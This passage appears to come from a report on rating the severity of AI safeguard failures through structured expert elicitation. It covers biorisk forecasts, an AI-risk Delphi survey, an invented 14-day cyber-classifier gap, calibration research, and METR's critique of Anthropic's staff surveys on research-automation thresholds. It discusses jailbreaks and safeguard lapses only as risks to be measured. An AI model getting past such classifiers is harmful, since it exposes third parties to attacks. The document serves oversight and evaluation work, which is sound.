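An organiser can also ask directly for the probability of the final outcome under stated conditions, without asking about its parts. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for biological weapons in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. Their panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-seven of the experts knew both biosecurity and practical laboratory work.

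The outcome was an epidemic in 2028 that people had caused, deliberately or by accident, and that killed more than 100,000. The panel first gave its forecast without any condition, then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular ability. Some scenarios referred to test results in the first quarter of 2026, so the condition had a date as well as a measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

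| Condition | Median probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about failed experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by companies that make DNA and RNA to order | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers on the effect of AI's abilities. The 0.3% is a forecast for 2028 with whatever AI each expert expected to exist by then, so it is not a no-AI baseline.

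With this form of question, experts don't have to accept anyone's model of how an attack works, can allow for routes that a model would leave out, and need to give far fewer numbers. But a single probability doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Two experts may both say 1.25%, one because she expects many attackers who each have a tiny chance of succeeding, and the other because he expects a few who each have a good chance. They would disagree about which safeguard matters most, but a reader couldn't tell that from their numbers.

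The threshold also discards information. An epidemic that killed 90,000 people would not count, while one that killed 10 million would count the same as one that killed 100,001. The forecasts therefore give only a minimum for the expected harm. A 0.3% chance means at least 300 expected deaths a year, and a 1.25% chance means at least 1,250.

#### Why 0.4% does not price one safeguard

The last two rows of the table show the combined forecast effect of a package of protective measures, so they don't isolate the effect of AI safeguards. With the package in place, the risk falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes almost nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% forecast. Under the package, AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and governments require companies that make genetic material to check their customers and orders.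 The institute's description of the package also includes a ban on releasing the models' weights, the numbers that would let anyone run a copy without its safeguards.

For example, the package can be treated as two barriers, one on AI models and one on orders of genetic material, each assumed to let through a third of the extra risk. One barrier alone would cut the extra risk from 0.95 percentage points to about 0.32, and the two together would cut it to about 0.11, which gives a total close to the panel's 0.4%. Adding the AI barrier to an unprotected world would remove 0.63 points of risk, three times the 0.21 points that its failure would add if the screening of orders still worked.

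The combined figure also doesn't show that the barriers are equally strong. The failure of the AI safeguards might add 0.05 percentage points to the risk if screening provided nearly all the protection, or 0.8 if screening provided almost none. Both are compatible with a combined risk of 0.4%, yet they differ by a factor of 16.

Because each median comes from a separate question, the difference between two medians may also not match the median of the experts' individual differences. Suppose three experts put the risk without the measures at 0.5%, 1.25% and 5%, and the risk with them at 0.4%, 0.2% and 4%, respectively. The medians are 1.25% and 0.4%, which suggests a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. But the experts' individual reductions are 0.1, 1.05 and 1 percentage points, with a median of 1. An organiser who wants a difference should therefore have each expert estimate it, or calculate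 it for each expert before combining the answers.

Even a separate figure for AI safeguards would be too broad for a severity rating, because it would describe protection across the whole industry, while a finding concerns one company's classifier, often for a few days and for part of its traffic. The organiser could ask about that failure directly by writing two versions of a question that differ only in whether the classifier worked. But the experts would then have to judge a tiny change in an already small probability, and few people can tell whether a risk rose from 0.300% to 0.301% or to 0.310%.

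It helps to tie the condition to something measurable. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of a laboratory trial that measures how much AI helps people with biological work. They associated a fivefold uplift in that trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A developer could similarly tie a question about a safeguard to the results of a trial run with and without it, though someone would still have to judge how far those results apply to real attackers.

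### Sorting harm into broad levels

The largest of the three panels used categories. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination and loss of privacy to cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. They used the Delphi method, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw the group's answers and anonymous reasons and could revise their own answers. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds. Experts rated severity only in areas they knew, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

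The severity scale had five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Each expert divided 100 points among them to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Someone could give 10 points to minor harm, 50 to substantial, 30 to severe and 10 to catastrophic. This is better than choosing a single level because it lets experts show how unsure they are.

Each level had a description for each of ten areas of harm. Substantial financial loss, for example, meant $1 million to $100 million. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable unquantified harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts gave one set of answers for a future in which organisations and governments carry on as they are, and another for one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

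These five risks had the highest average severity if nothing changes, with negligible scored as 1 and catastrophic as 5:

| Risk | Average severity | Average probability of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

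The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic efforts, five remained above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The probability of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of what experts believe, not measured frequencies. They add that AI risk specialists may be more worried than other experts, and people who volunteer for such a survey more worried still.

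#### Problems with the scale

The average scores are hard to interpret because the levels are not equally far apart. A risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophic harm has an average score of 3, and so does a risk that is certain to do substantial harm. The expected financial loss is at least $50 billion for the first risk and at most $100 million for the second.

The dollar scale also has a gap between "severe", which ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. Saeri and colleagues had raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot, because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they left the level below unchanged. They also doubt that the descriptions within one level are equivalent. A permanent dictatorship might be closer to 100 million deaths than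 to one million.

The descriptions of the two futures are also vague. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic efforts short so as not to anchor the experts on a particular budget, and they accept that different experts probably imagined different policies. The descriptions also don't specify what to compare AI's harm with, so the experts had to decide for themselves. Murray and colleagues note that estimates of the total damage from cybercrime already run to hundreds of billions of dollars. An expert who counts every attack in which a criminal used AI could easily reach the catastrophic level, while one who counts only the damage that AI added might stay well below it.

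#### Why a ranking of risks cannot rate a finding

This ranking compares subjects, but a severity rating has to distinguish between failures within one subject. The classifier in the invented finding blocked help with cyberattacks, which are near the top of the ranking. If that alone made the finding severe, it would be severe whether the classifier had failed for one minute or a year, on one account or all of them.

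The subjects are also very broad. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the subject of weapons and cyberattacks covers both states' autonomous weapons programmes and individuals who misuse an ordinary AI tool. A finding may also fit more than one subject. The invented finding could count as a cyberattack risk or as a security weakness in an AI system under the definitions in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the same study. A developer who wanted a lower rating could choose whichever subject ranked lower.

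Most importantly, the experts estimated total harm worldwide over five years, not how much any particular safeguard would change it. Saeri and colleagues say they did not assess which measures would work. A two-week safeguard gap at one company could not visibly change an estimate of 21% with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 27.5%.

The ranking can help a developer decide which safeguards to inspect most often. The point system is also worth reusing if its levels leave no gaps and the experts use them to rate the added harm from one failure.

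### Three questions for the invented finding

For the invented finding, decomposition is the most promising form, because the developer's records already supply part of the answer. SaferAI's four factors need some changes. The first becomes the number of attackers who benefited from the gap, which the logs can limit. Attempts per attacker disappear as a separate factor, since the experts can more easily judge whether an attacker did any extra damage at all within 12 months. The organiser also writes the reference case into every question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the panel's medians are as follows:

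| Part | Question for each expert | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who found the gap | How many people or groups who meant to damage someone else's systems received, during the 14 days, at least one answer that the working classifier would have blocked? | 4 |
| Chance of extra damage | Take one of these attackers at random. What is the chance that they did damage within 12 months that they would not have done if the classifier had been working? | 2% |
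| Damage per success | When that happens, how much do the victims lose in total, in US dollars, beyond what this attacker would have cost them anyway? | $5 million |

Multiplying the three gives

4 × 0.02 × $5 million = $0.4 million

"Found the gap" includes attackers who came through it by luck and never noticed anything wrong. An expert who thought only of deliberate discovery would give a lower number, so the question describes what the attacker received, not what they knew. It also avoids the word "useful" because experts would disagree about which answers were useful, and the second question already covers whether an answer made a difference.

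The log search in the invented finding turned up 90 accounts with requests that the repaired classifier would have blocked. If no two attackers shared an account, there were at most 90 attackers, and an expert who answers 200 has misread the question or the background sheet. A median of 4 means the panel thinks most of the 90 accounts belonged to harmless users, or to people whose requests the model itself refused.

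The 2% is low because the attacker has to go ahead, succeed, and have needed the blocked answer to do so. If they could have got the same help from another model or a colleague, the damage is part of the reference case and counts as zero. The organiser could split this question into three, but each extra question takes interview time, and splitting helps only if the experts know more about the parts than about the whole.

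The $0.4 million is an average over many imagined repeats of the same failure. If the four attackers acted independently and each had a 2% chance, there would be a 92% chance that none of them did any extra damage. In the other 8% of cases, the loss would be around $5 million or more. The lack of a known attack is therefore likely under this estimate, and is weak evidence that the failure was harmless.

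The wording "per success" also matters. Suppose one of the four attackers is a capable group with a 5% chance of doing $7.4 million in extra damage, and the other three are beginners, each with a 1% chance of doing $1 million. The expected total is again $0.4 million. The average damage per success is $5 million, because the capable group accounts for most of the expected successes and so gets most of the weight. If the experts averaged over the four attackers instead, they would get $2.6 million, and the total would fall to about $0.2 million.

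Multiplying medians is only a first check. The experts' ranges for the number of attackers and the damage will probably extend much further above the median than below it, as they did in SaferAI's panel. If so, the mean added harm is likely to be higher than $0.4 million, and estimating how much higher requires a simulation with the full ranges.

As a cross-check, the organiser can ask each expert directly, before showing her the three parts, what average loss the gap added compared with a working classifier. Suppose one expert says $4 million, but her three answers multiply to $0.4 million. She may have misjudged one of the parts, or she may be thinking of a route that the formula leaves out. For example, an attacker could have posted the model's answers on a criminal forum, where people who never used the exposed traffic could find them. The organiser would then ask all five experts a fourth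 question about such copies.

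## Choosing experts and taking their individual estimates

The three questions about the invented finding require different kinds of knowledge. Someone who studies criminal hackers may know roughly how many attackers were behind the 90 accounts, but may never have seen a company's bill after an attack. The organiser therefore chooses the five experts by field and looks for people who are unlikely to make the same mistakes as each other.

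### Who sits on the panel

One way to fill the seats is this:

| Seat | What this person knows | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | How criminal groups choose tools and targets, and whether they would notice an unfiltered route | May assume that most attackers are as capable as the groups they study |
| Defence | Where attacks on companies fail, from handling break-ins | Mostly sees attacks that got far enough to need a response |
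| Losses | What victims pay, for example from insurance claims | May overlook losses that nobody insures |
| The affected system | How AI models answer, refuse and get misused | May confuse what a model can do with what people do with it |
| Forecasting | How to turn vague beliefs into probabilities | Depends on the others for facts |

The forecasting seat is useful because knowing a subject does not guarantee good probabilities. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992), a review of the evidence for the NRC, describes an experiment in which 72 people gave probabilities for how far 12 share prices would move in two weeks. The statisticians scored best, and the bankers came last, behind the students. All but three of the 72 would have done better by giving every outcome the same probability. Share prices are close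 to unpredictable, so the bankers had little chance to use what they knew, but they also failed to allow for that unpredictability in their probabilities.

Five seats may seem few. How much a larger panel helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If all the experts are equally good, the typical error of their average, compared with that of a single expert, is

√((1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*)

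where *n* is the number of experts and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Suppose colleagues at one company have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five of them cuts the error to 77% of one person's, and averaging 16 cuts it only a little further, to 73%. Five people from different fields with a correlation of 0.2 would get it down to 60%. Nobody knows the true correlations in advance, but the formula shows why an organiser should spend effort on finding different people before finding more of them.

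One problem with a mixed panel is that each question falls outside somebody's field. In the valve study, the organisers let experts skip questions and asked them afterwards to rate their own expertise from 1 to 5. According to the NRC, neither the project team nor its reviewers thought this worked very well. The NRC also mentions restricting each expert to their own field, but none of its pilots tried this. With five people, that restriction could leave only one to answer the question about damage. It seems better to look for experts who can answer all three questions sensibly, and to record which questions each expert felt unsure about.

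### People who work for the developer

The engineers who built the classifier know most about how it failed, but they also have an interest in a low rating. Under the NRC's rule for the equivalent case, people who work for a plant operator, or get substantial support from one, should not give estimates unless nobody else in the field has their knowledge. The NRC's guidance also cites earlier advice to ask every candidate for a written statement of possible conflicts of interest.

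Excluding insiders completely would waste what they know. Winkler and colleagues describe how the organisers of NUREG-1150, the large reactor study of 1990, used an insider's knowledge without putting the insider on the panel. An employee of a pump manufacturer, who had information about how a pump would behave under severe stress, testified to the panel, and its members decided how much weight to give the testimony.

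For the invented finding, an engineer from the developer can explain how the traffic was routed and what the logs record, answer questions, and leave before anyone gives an estimate. The engineer can still influence the estimates by choosing which facts to mention, so the reviewer should be able to look at the logs directly.

Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. A company that sells security tests may benefit if regulators take failures more seriously, and a researcher at a rival developer may benefit if the developer being assessed looks careless. Experts can also have incentives unrelated to money. In another study in the review, nine doctors examined 1,531 patients and greatly overestimated the probability of pneumonia. One possible reason is that missing a case has worse consequences than a false alarm. A security specialist who expects more blame for underrating a failure than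 for overrating it may similarly rate failures too severely.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has used its own staff as a kind of panel, though to judge a model's abilities rather than a failed safeguard. It asked them whether a new Claude model could do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, which would put the model past a threshold in the company's safety policy.

Automated tests could no longer settle whether Claude Opus 4.5 had reached the threshold. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety, Anthropic reports that the model exceeded the limits on most tasks in one set of tests. It scored 0.604 on another set, where ruling out the threshold required a score below 0.6.

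The company therefore also consulted 18 technical staff, most of them from among the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, took notes, and estimated how much more productive it made them. Anthropic also asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher. It would treat the survey as ruling out the threshold if fewer than half said yes and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold.

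None of the 18 staff thought the model had crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The median improvement was 100%, a doubling of output, but the mean was 220%, or 3.2 times the old output. The result would have missed the target if Anthropic had used the mean. The other half of the rule was lenient, since eight of the 18 could have said yes without changing the outcome. Still, the staff had experience of the model and a fixed task, which is more than many opinion surveys offer. Anthropic described the method as new and expected to change it.

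For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff, and this time their answers were its main evidence. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, had access to the survey questions and gives the wording in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. METR rated this a significant problem.

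It had smaller objections to the survey's framing. The title named the safety level at stake, and the introduction told staff that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which could have anchored people to low answers.

Five of the 16 participants at first chose a rating higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

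Even without pressure, checking only the worrying answers biases the result downward. Suppose three people misread a question and answer too high, while three others misread it and answer too low. An organiser who follows up only on the high answers will correct the first three mistakes and miss the other three. The organiser should therefore ask everyone the same follow-up questions.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer Zvi quotes another critic, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but saw a "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure". The staff knew which answer would be convenient for their employer.

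METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of this model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it found the survey inadequate, so it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It dropped two further criticisms because it expected Anthropic to disclose the unanswered question and to add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but removed nothing from it.

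METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either adding an option such as "<1%" or letting respondents enter any percentage. For a severity panel, letting respondents enter any percentage is the most valuable of these. It follows from the formula above that more respondents from the same company would help less than a few from outside it.

### One expert's session

Suppose the defence seat in the invented finding goes to an incident responder, someone who helps companies after a break-in. She signs a conflict statement, then completes her 90 minutes of training before she sees any evidence. The NRC recommends training experts before showing them the data because they may otherwise settle on a position when they first look at it.

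In training, the expert practises on questions with known answers, such as the length of a river, by giving a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the answer. The organiser reveals the answers straight away. If four out of ten fall outside her ranges, she learns that her ranges tend to be too narrow, which a lecture on bias would probably not teach her. She also practises with very small probabilities, because treating 1% and 0.1% as equally "tiny" could change the panel's result tenfold.

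Then she gets the evidence pack, which describes what the classifier blocked, how it failed, the reference case and the results of the log search. It also gives published figures on attacks and losses, with their sources and limits. For a study of air pollution and deaths, the organisers gave their experts two-page summaries of the relevant articles. Similar summaries would suit a panel with only five or six hours for reading. The pack leaves out the provisional rating that the developer assigned in the first week.

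Giving experts the same pack can bring their estimates closer together without making them more accurate. Winkler and colleagues describe an exercise in which eight teams estimated the probability that a reactor cooling system would fail. At first, the highest estimate was 25 times the lowest. When all the teams used the same fault tree and data, the difference almost disappeared, but nobody knew the true value. The organiser should therefore ask the responder what she thinks is missing from the pack.

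The one-hour interview begins with the responder explaining each question in her own words, because even specialists can misread a question. In the NRC's operator-error pilot, the organisers asked how likely a condition was to cause a mistake, and several experts answered how often the condition occurred. One still misunderstood after repeated explanations, so the organisers left out that person's estimate. The responder could similarly estimate the chance that an attacker does any damage, instead of the chance of damage that a working classifier would have prevented.

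Next, she lists reasons why the number of attackers might be high or low before giving any figures. The organiser asks her to imagine that the true number turned out to be above 10, her highest value, and to explain how that could have happened. She says that one account might have belonged to someone reselling access to other criminals, and raises the value to 15. The organiser then asks the same about her lowest value.

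Meyer and Booker (1990), in *Common Problems in the Elicitation and Analysis of Expert Opinion*, warn that interviewers can unintentionally change an expert's thinking. Interviewers can reduce this risk by reading the follow-up questions from a script and avoiding reactions such as "that seems high".

Finally, she explains each number in two or three sentences and checks the organiser's record. If investigators later trace an attack to one of the accounts, her explanations will show which estimate has to change. She does not see anyone else's figures until the panel meets.

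### Fixed quantiles or four questions

The organiser can ask each expert for fixed quantiles, usually 5%, 50% and 95%. All the answers then have the same meaning and can go straight into a simulation. But the expert has to find the point that leaves exactly a 5% chance on one side, and most people don't think about their work that way.

The IDEA protocol instead uses four questions, much like those SaferAI's panel answered. The expert gives the lowest value, the highest value, a best guess and their confidence in the range, in that order. For example, the responder might say that between 1 and 15 attackers found the gap, with a best guess of 4 and 70% confidence.

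Another expert may have given a range at 80% confidence, so the analyst has to convert both to a common level before comparing them. To get from 70% to 90%, the simplest method stretches each side of the range by 90/70:

lower limit = 4 − (4 − 1) × 90/70 ≈ 0.1

upper limit = 4 + (15 − 4) × 90/70 ≈ 18.1

Her 90% range is therefore roughly 0 to 18 attackers.

This method assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the width of the range. It usually grows more slowly, because values far from the best guess are less likely than values near it. If the responder's uncertainty followed a bell curve, stretching a 70% range by 90/70 would produce a range with only about 82% confidence. To reach 90%, the analyst would have to stretch the range by a factor of about 1.59, which would put the upper limit at 21 or 22.

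The simple stretch can also give impossible values. If the responder puts the chance of extra damage at 2%, with a 70% range of 0.4% to 8%, the lower limit becomes slightly negative. Stretching the ratios between her estimate and its limits, instead of the differences, avoids this and gives about 0.25% to 12%. The organiser should choose the method in advance, because it affects the upper limit, and show the responder the new range. She can change the range if she doesn't believe it.

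The fourth question is essential. In an experiment that Winkler and colleagues review, people gave a best guess and two limits between which they were "reasonably certain" the truth would lie. The truth fell outside those limits 42% of the time. Nobody can tell how overconfident they were, because "reasonably certain" may mean 60% to one person and 95% to another.

Describing the limits differently doesn't help much either. When business students gave ranges meant to miss the true value 2% of the time, the ranges missed it 46% of the time. A second group's ranges were meant to miss 0.2% of the time and missed 40%. A third group gave the lowest and highest possible values, and their ranges missed 47% of the time. People seem to give ranges of about the same width however the organiser describes the limits.

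Some good evidence supports fixed quantiles. Weather forecasters who gave quantiles for the next high and low temperatures were very well calibrated, while colleagues who gave probabilities for fixed intervals around their median were not. But forecasters make such predictions every day. For people who don't, it seems reasonable to start with the four questions and then ask them to confirm the 90% range, which the simulation needs anyway.

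### How overconfident experts are

Researchers measure overconfidence by counting how often the truth falls outside the stated range. The review by Winkler and colleagues includes these results:

| Who answered, and about what | Share that should have fallen outside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| Business students, general knowledge | 2% | 46% |
| Space experts, reliability of space systems | 10% | 44% |
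| Weather forecasters, average temperature and rainfall over the next few days | 2% | 30% |
| Auditors, values in company accounts | 20% | 14% |
| Weather forecasters, high and low temperatures | 25% | 21% |

The auditors were slightly too cautious on this measure, although their widest ranges missed 7% of the time instead of the 2% they should have. Other weather forecasters did even better with rain. Across 17,514 forecasts from Chicago, their stated probabilities almost perfectly matched how often it rained.

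These forecasters had a repetitive task, good data, quick feedback and rewards for accuracy. Meyer and Booker argue that feedback calibrates people only if it is immediate, frequent and specific to the task. Experts who rate safeguard failures rarely get any feedback, so they probably resemble the space specialists more than the Chicago forecasters. Their task may also be harder, and harder tasks tend to make overconfidence worse.

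If errors follow a bell curve, a range that should miss the true value 10% of the time but misses it 44% of the time is less than half as wide as it should be. Meyer and Booker similarly report that people estimate a quantity's variation at only a quarter to a half of the real variation. For the invented finding, the responder's upper limit of 18 attackers may therefore be too low even after the conversion to 90%, because that conversion relies on her stated 70% being accurate.

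Practice with feedback often helps, but how much it helps varies widely. In one experiment with students, extensive feedback cut the share of ranges that missed the true value from 50% to 6%, when it should have been 2%. In another, training only cut the share from 41% to 40%. Both experiments used ordinary people, and neither shows how far the improvement carries over to questions about cybercrime. The NRC is more pessimistic about bias training in general and says that nothing can eliminate such biases.

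Asking experts for reasons against their answers has some experimental support. In a study that Winkler and colleagues describe, people became better calibrated when they listed reasons for and against their answers, almost entirely because of the reasons against. The organiser therefore asks the responder how her limits could turn out to be wrong. This takes a few minutes and gives the other experts something to discuss later.

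The organiser can also score experts on seed questions and give more weight to those who do well. Doubling everybody's range would be cruder, and experts who expect it may give narrower ranges.

### Anchoring and attempts to reduce it

Anchoring affects the middle of a range as well as its width. An expert with little data often starts from a similar case and adjusts, but may choose a poor starting point or adjust too little. The NRC considers this unavoidable when data are scarce. In its operator-error pilot, the experts began every question by discussing examples from their own experience and started their estimates from those examples.

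The order of the questions might affect the estimates. Winkler and colleagues suggest asking about extreme values first, so that experts don't fix on a central value and build a narrow range around it. The IDEA protocol follows the same logic by asking for the best guess third. But Winkler and colleagues' review also includes an experiment that found better calibration when people gave the central values first. Since it's unclear which order is better, the organiser's safest course is to use the same one for everybody.

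Another remedy is to hide starting values. The organiser can easily withhold the provisional rating, and the responder loses nothing by not seeing it. But a baseline may contain real information about how often attacks succeed, so the organiser can ask for one estimate before showing it to the responder and another afterwards, and record both. The difference would give a rough idea of how much the baseline moved her estimate, though some of that movement may be justified.

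The review includes no direct test of hiding a starting value, and one experiment suggests that showing people some numbers can help. Researchers compared five ways of asking about uncertain quantities, and the share of true values that fell in the extreme tails of people's estimates ranged from 5% to 34%. In some versions, the experimenters chose the values and people judged how likely each was. Winkler and colleagues suspect that these values acted as anchors and improved calibration by accident. If so, several widely spaced numbers may do less harm than a single one, but the experiment used non-experts and had a different purpose.

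Reference events are past cases that experts can compare with the one they are rating. They may reduce the influence of personal experience, since according to Meyer and Booker people think a rare event is more frequent if they have lived through one. An incident responder, for example, may have spent a month on a ransomware attack that nearly closed a hospital, and has probably never been called to a company that had no incident.

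The review has no experiment on reference events either, so the case for using them rests on reasoning. A list of only famous attacks would raise estimates, so the organiser should also include small losses and safeguard failures that led to no known harm. Those are harder to find because companies rarely publish them.

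## Discussion and revision among the experts

At the end of the third week, the organiser of the invented panel has five sets of private estimates that probably differ. Some of the differences come from facts that only one expert knows, and some from misread questions. Discussion can correct both, but it can also lead experts to defer to a colleague because that person is senior or sounds very sure.

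The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol are both designed to let experts share what they know without pressure to agree. In each, experts estimate privately, learn what the others think and why, and then estimate privately again. The main difference is that experts talk to one another in the IDEA protocol but not in the Delphi method.

### The Delphi method

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, define a Delphi procedure by four features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback, and a statistical summary as the group's answer. The experts fill in questionnaires and never learn who gave which answer, so they can judge an argument on its merits and change their minds without losing face. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) treats anonymity as the point of the design because it stops the most senior participant from setting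 the answer in the first round.

In the classic Delphi method, the experts first name the issues that matter, and the organiser turns these into a questionnaire, which the experts answer with numbers. The organiser sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers, and asks anyone outside that range to explain why. Everyone reads the anonymous explanations and answers again. Most organisers skip the open first round and write the questions themselves.

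For the invented finding, suppose the five experts put the chance that an attacker did extra damage at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 10%. The median is 2% and the quartiles are 1% and 3%. The organiser asks the experts who said 0.5% and 10% for their reasons. The expert who said 10% replies that a group already inside a company's network would need only one good answer to complete the attack. In the next round, the others can take that case into account or explain why they think it is rare.

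#### When to stop

The organiser should decide before the first round when the rounds will end. According to *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025), a Delphi can stop at consensus, at stability or after a set number of rounds. That study stopped at consensus, which it reached once the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point on the scale and their standard deviation was at most 1.5.

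Requiring consensus is risky for a severity rating. If the rounds continue until the experts agree, the rule itself produces some of the agreement, because anyone who holds out makes more work for everybody. It is better to stop when the ratings are stable between rounds, since experts can settle on different answers. Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to add rounds to force agreement when panellists have fundamental reasons to differ.

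They suggest that three structured rounds are generally enough, though the evidence is thin. In one experiment they cite, the quality of estimates rose until the fourth round. In another, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. Adding rounds also leads more participants to drop out, and with five experts a single departure removes a fifth of the panel. A workable rule for the invented finding would be to stop when no expert's estimate has moved by more than a quarter since the previous round, or after three rounds at most. The rule should be applied to each expert's estimate rather than the median, because the median can stay at 2% while the expert who said 10% drops to 5%.

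### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the problem alone and answers the protocol's four questions about it. The organiser shows the group everyone's estimates, without names, and the written comments. The experts then discuss them, in a meeting or in writing, with a facilitator. Each expert then gives a second estimate in private, and the organiser averages the second estimates.

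Delphi feedback passes through the organiser, so an expert who finds a colleague's reason unclear has to wait a round for an answer. In IDEA, the experts can ask each other directly. The facilitator uses the discussion to find out whether people read the question differently, to bring out evidence that only some of them have, and to make them consider how they could be wrong. The discussion does not aim for agreement, and Murray and colleagues told the experts in their nine-model study that they did not have to change their first estimates.

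Sharing the experts' arguments alongside their estimates weakens anonymity. Even if the organiser removes the names, the members of a five-person panel will often guess that the estimate with a detailed argument about insurance claims came from the person who works in insurance.

### Whether accuracy improves

The best-known evidence on Delphi is a review by Rowe and Wright, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). In the studies they found that compared Delphi groups with the average judgment of people who never interacted, Delphi did better in 12 and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary meetings in five comparisons and worse in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

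These tallies count a narrow win the same as a large one, and many of the studies did not involve experts. Researchers often asked students about facts such as the diameter of Jupiter, used only two or three rounds and sent back only averages. People who know nothing about Jupiter have good reason to move towards the average, even when it comes from others who also know nothing about it.

Experts' knowledge of the subject seems to affect whether revision improves their estimates. In a 1971 experiment that Rowe and Wright describe, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields, and less accurate on questions outside them. On a mixed panel, discussion about the cost of an attack might therefore improve the loss specialist's estimate and worsen the AI specialist's.

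The kind of feedback matters too. In some experiments, control groups that answered again without feedback did as well as the groups that received it, or better. Rowe and Wright tested a possible explanation in 1996. Some of their participants saw the group's averages, some saw other people's reasons without averages, and some saw nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the truth, and they improved most overall. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend sending reasons from every panellist along with the average.

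#### Trials of IDEA with known answers

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of coral-eating starfish. They randomly assigned the participants to eight groups, which exchanged comments by email for ten days. Fifty-eight people stayed for the second estimate, and the researchers could later check the predictions for 13 of the 14 measurements.

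Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall, though the typical participant improved on only 67% of the guesses they changed. Six of the eight groups also became more accurate overall, but the gains were small. The typical group average improved on 52% of the questions where it changed (confidence interval 44% to 60%), which is not distinguishable from chance. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards.

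Some of the biggest gains came from catching plain errors during discussion. One participant had predicted 60 starfish for each two-minute stretch of an underwater survey, but noticed the mistake while the group was talking and changed the figure to 0.6. The true value was 0.14.

In another trial, described in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023), five groups of five people judged whether 25 published social science findings had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The repeat studies were already complete, but the participants were not supposed to know the results. Each person made 25 judgments, 625 in all. After discussion, 254 judgments moved closer to the truth, 121 moved away and 250 stayed the same. The improvements averaged 13 percentage points and the setbacks 11, so the average judgment moved about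 3 points closer to the truth.

Wintle and colleagues also used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Participants' scores started between about 0.13 and 0.25 and fell by 0.03 on average, and 20 of the 25 people improved.

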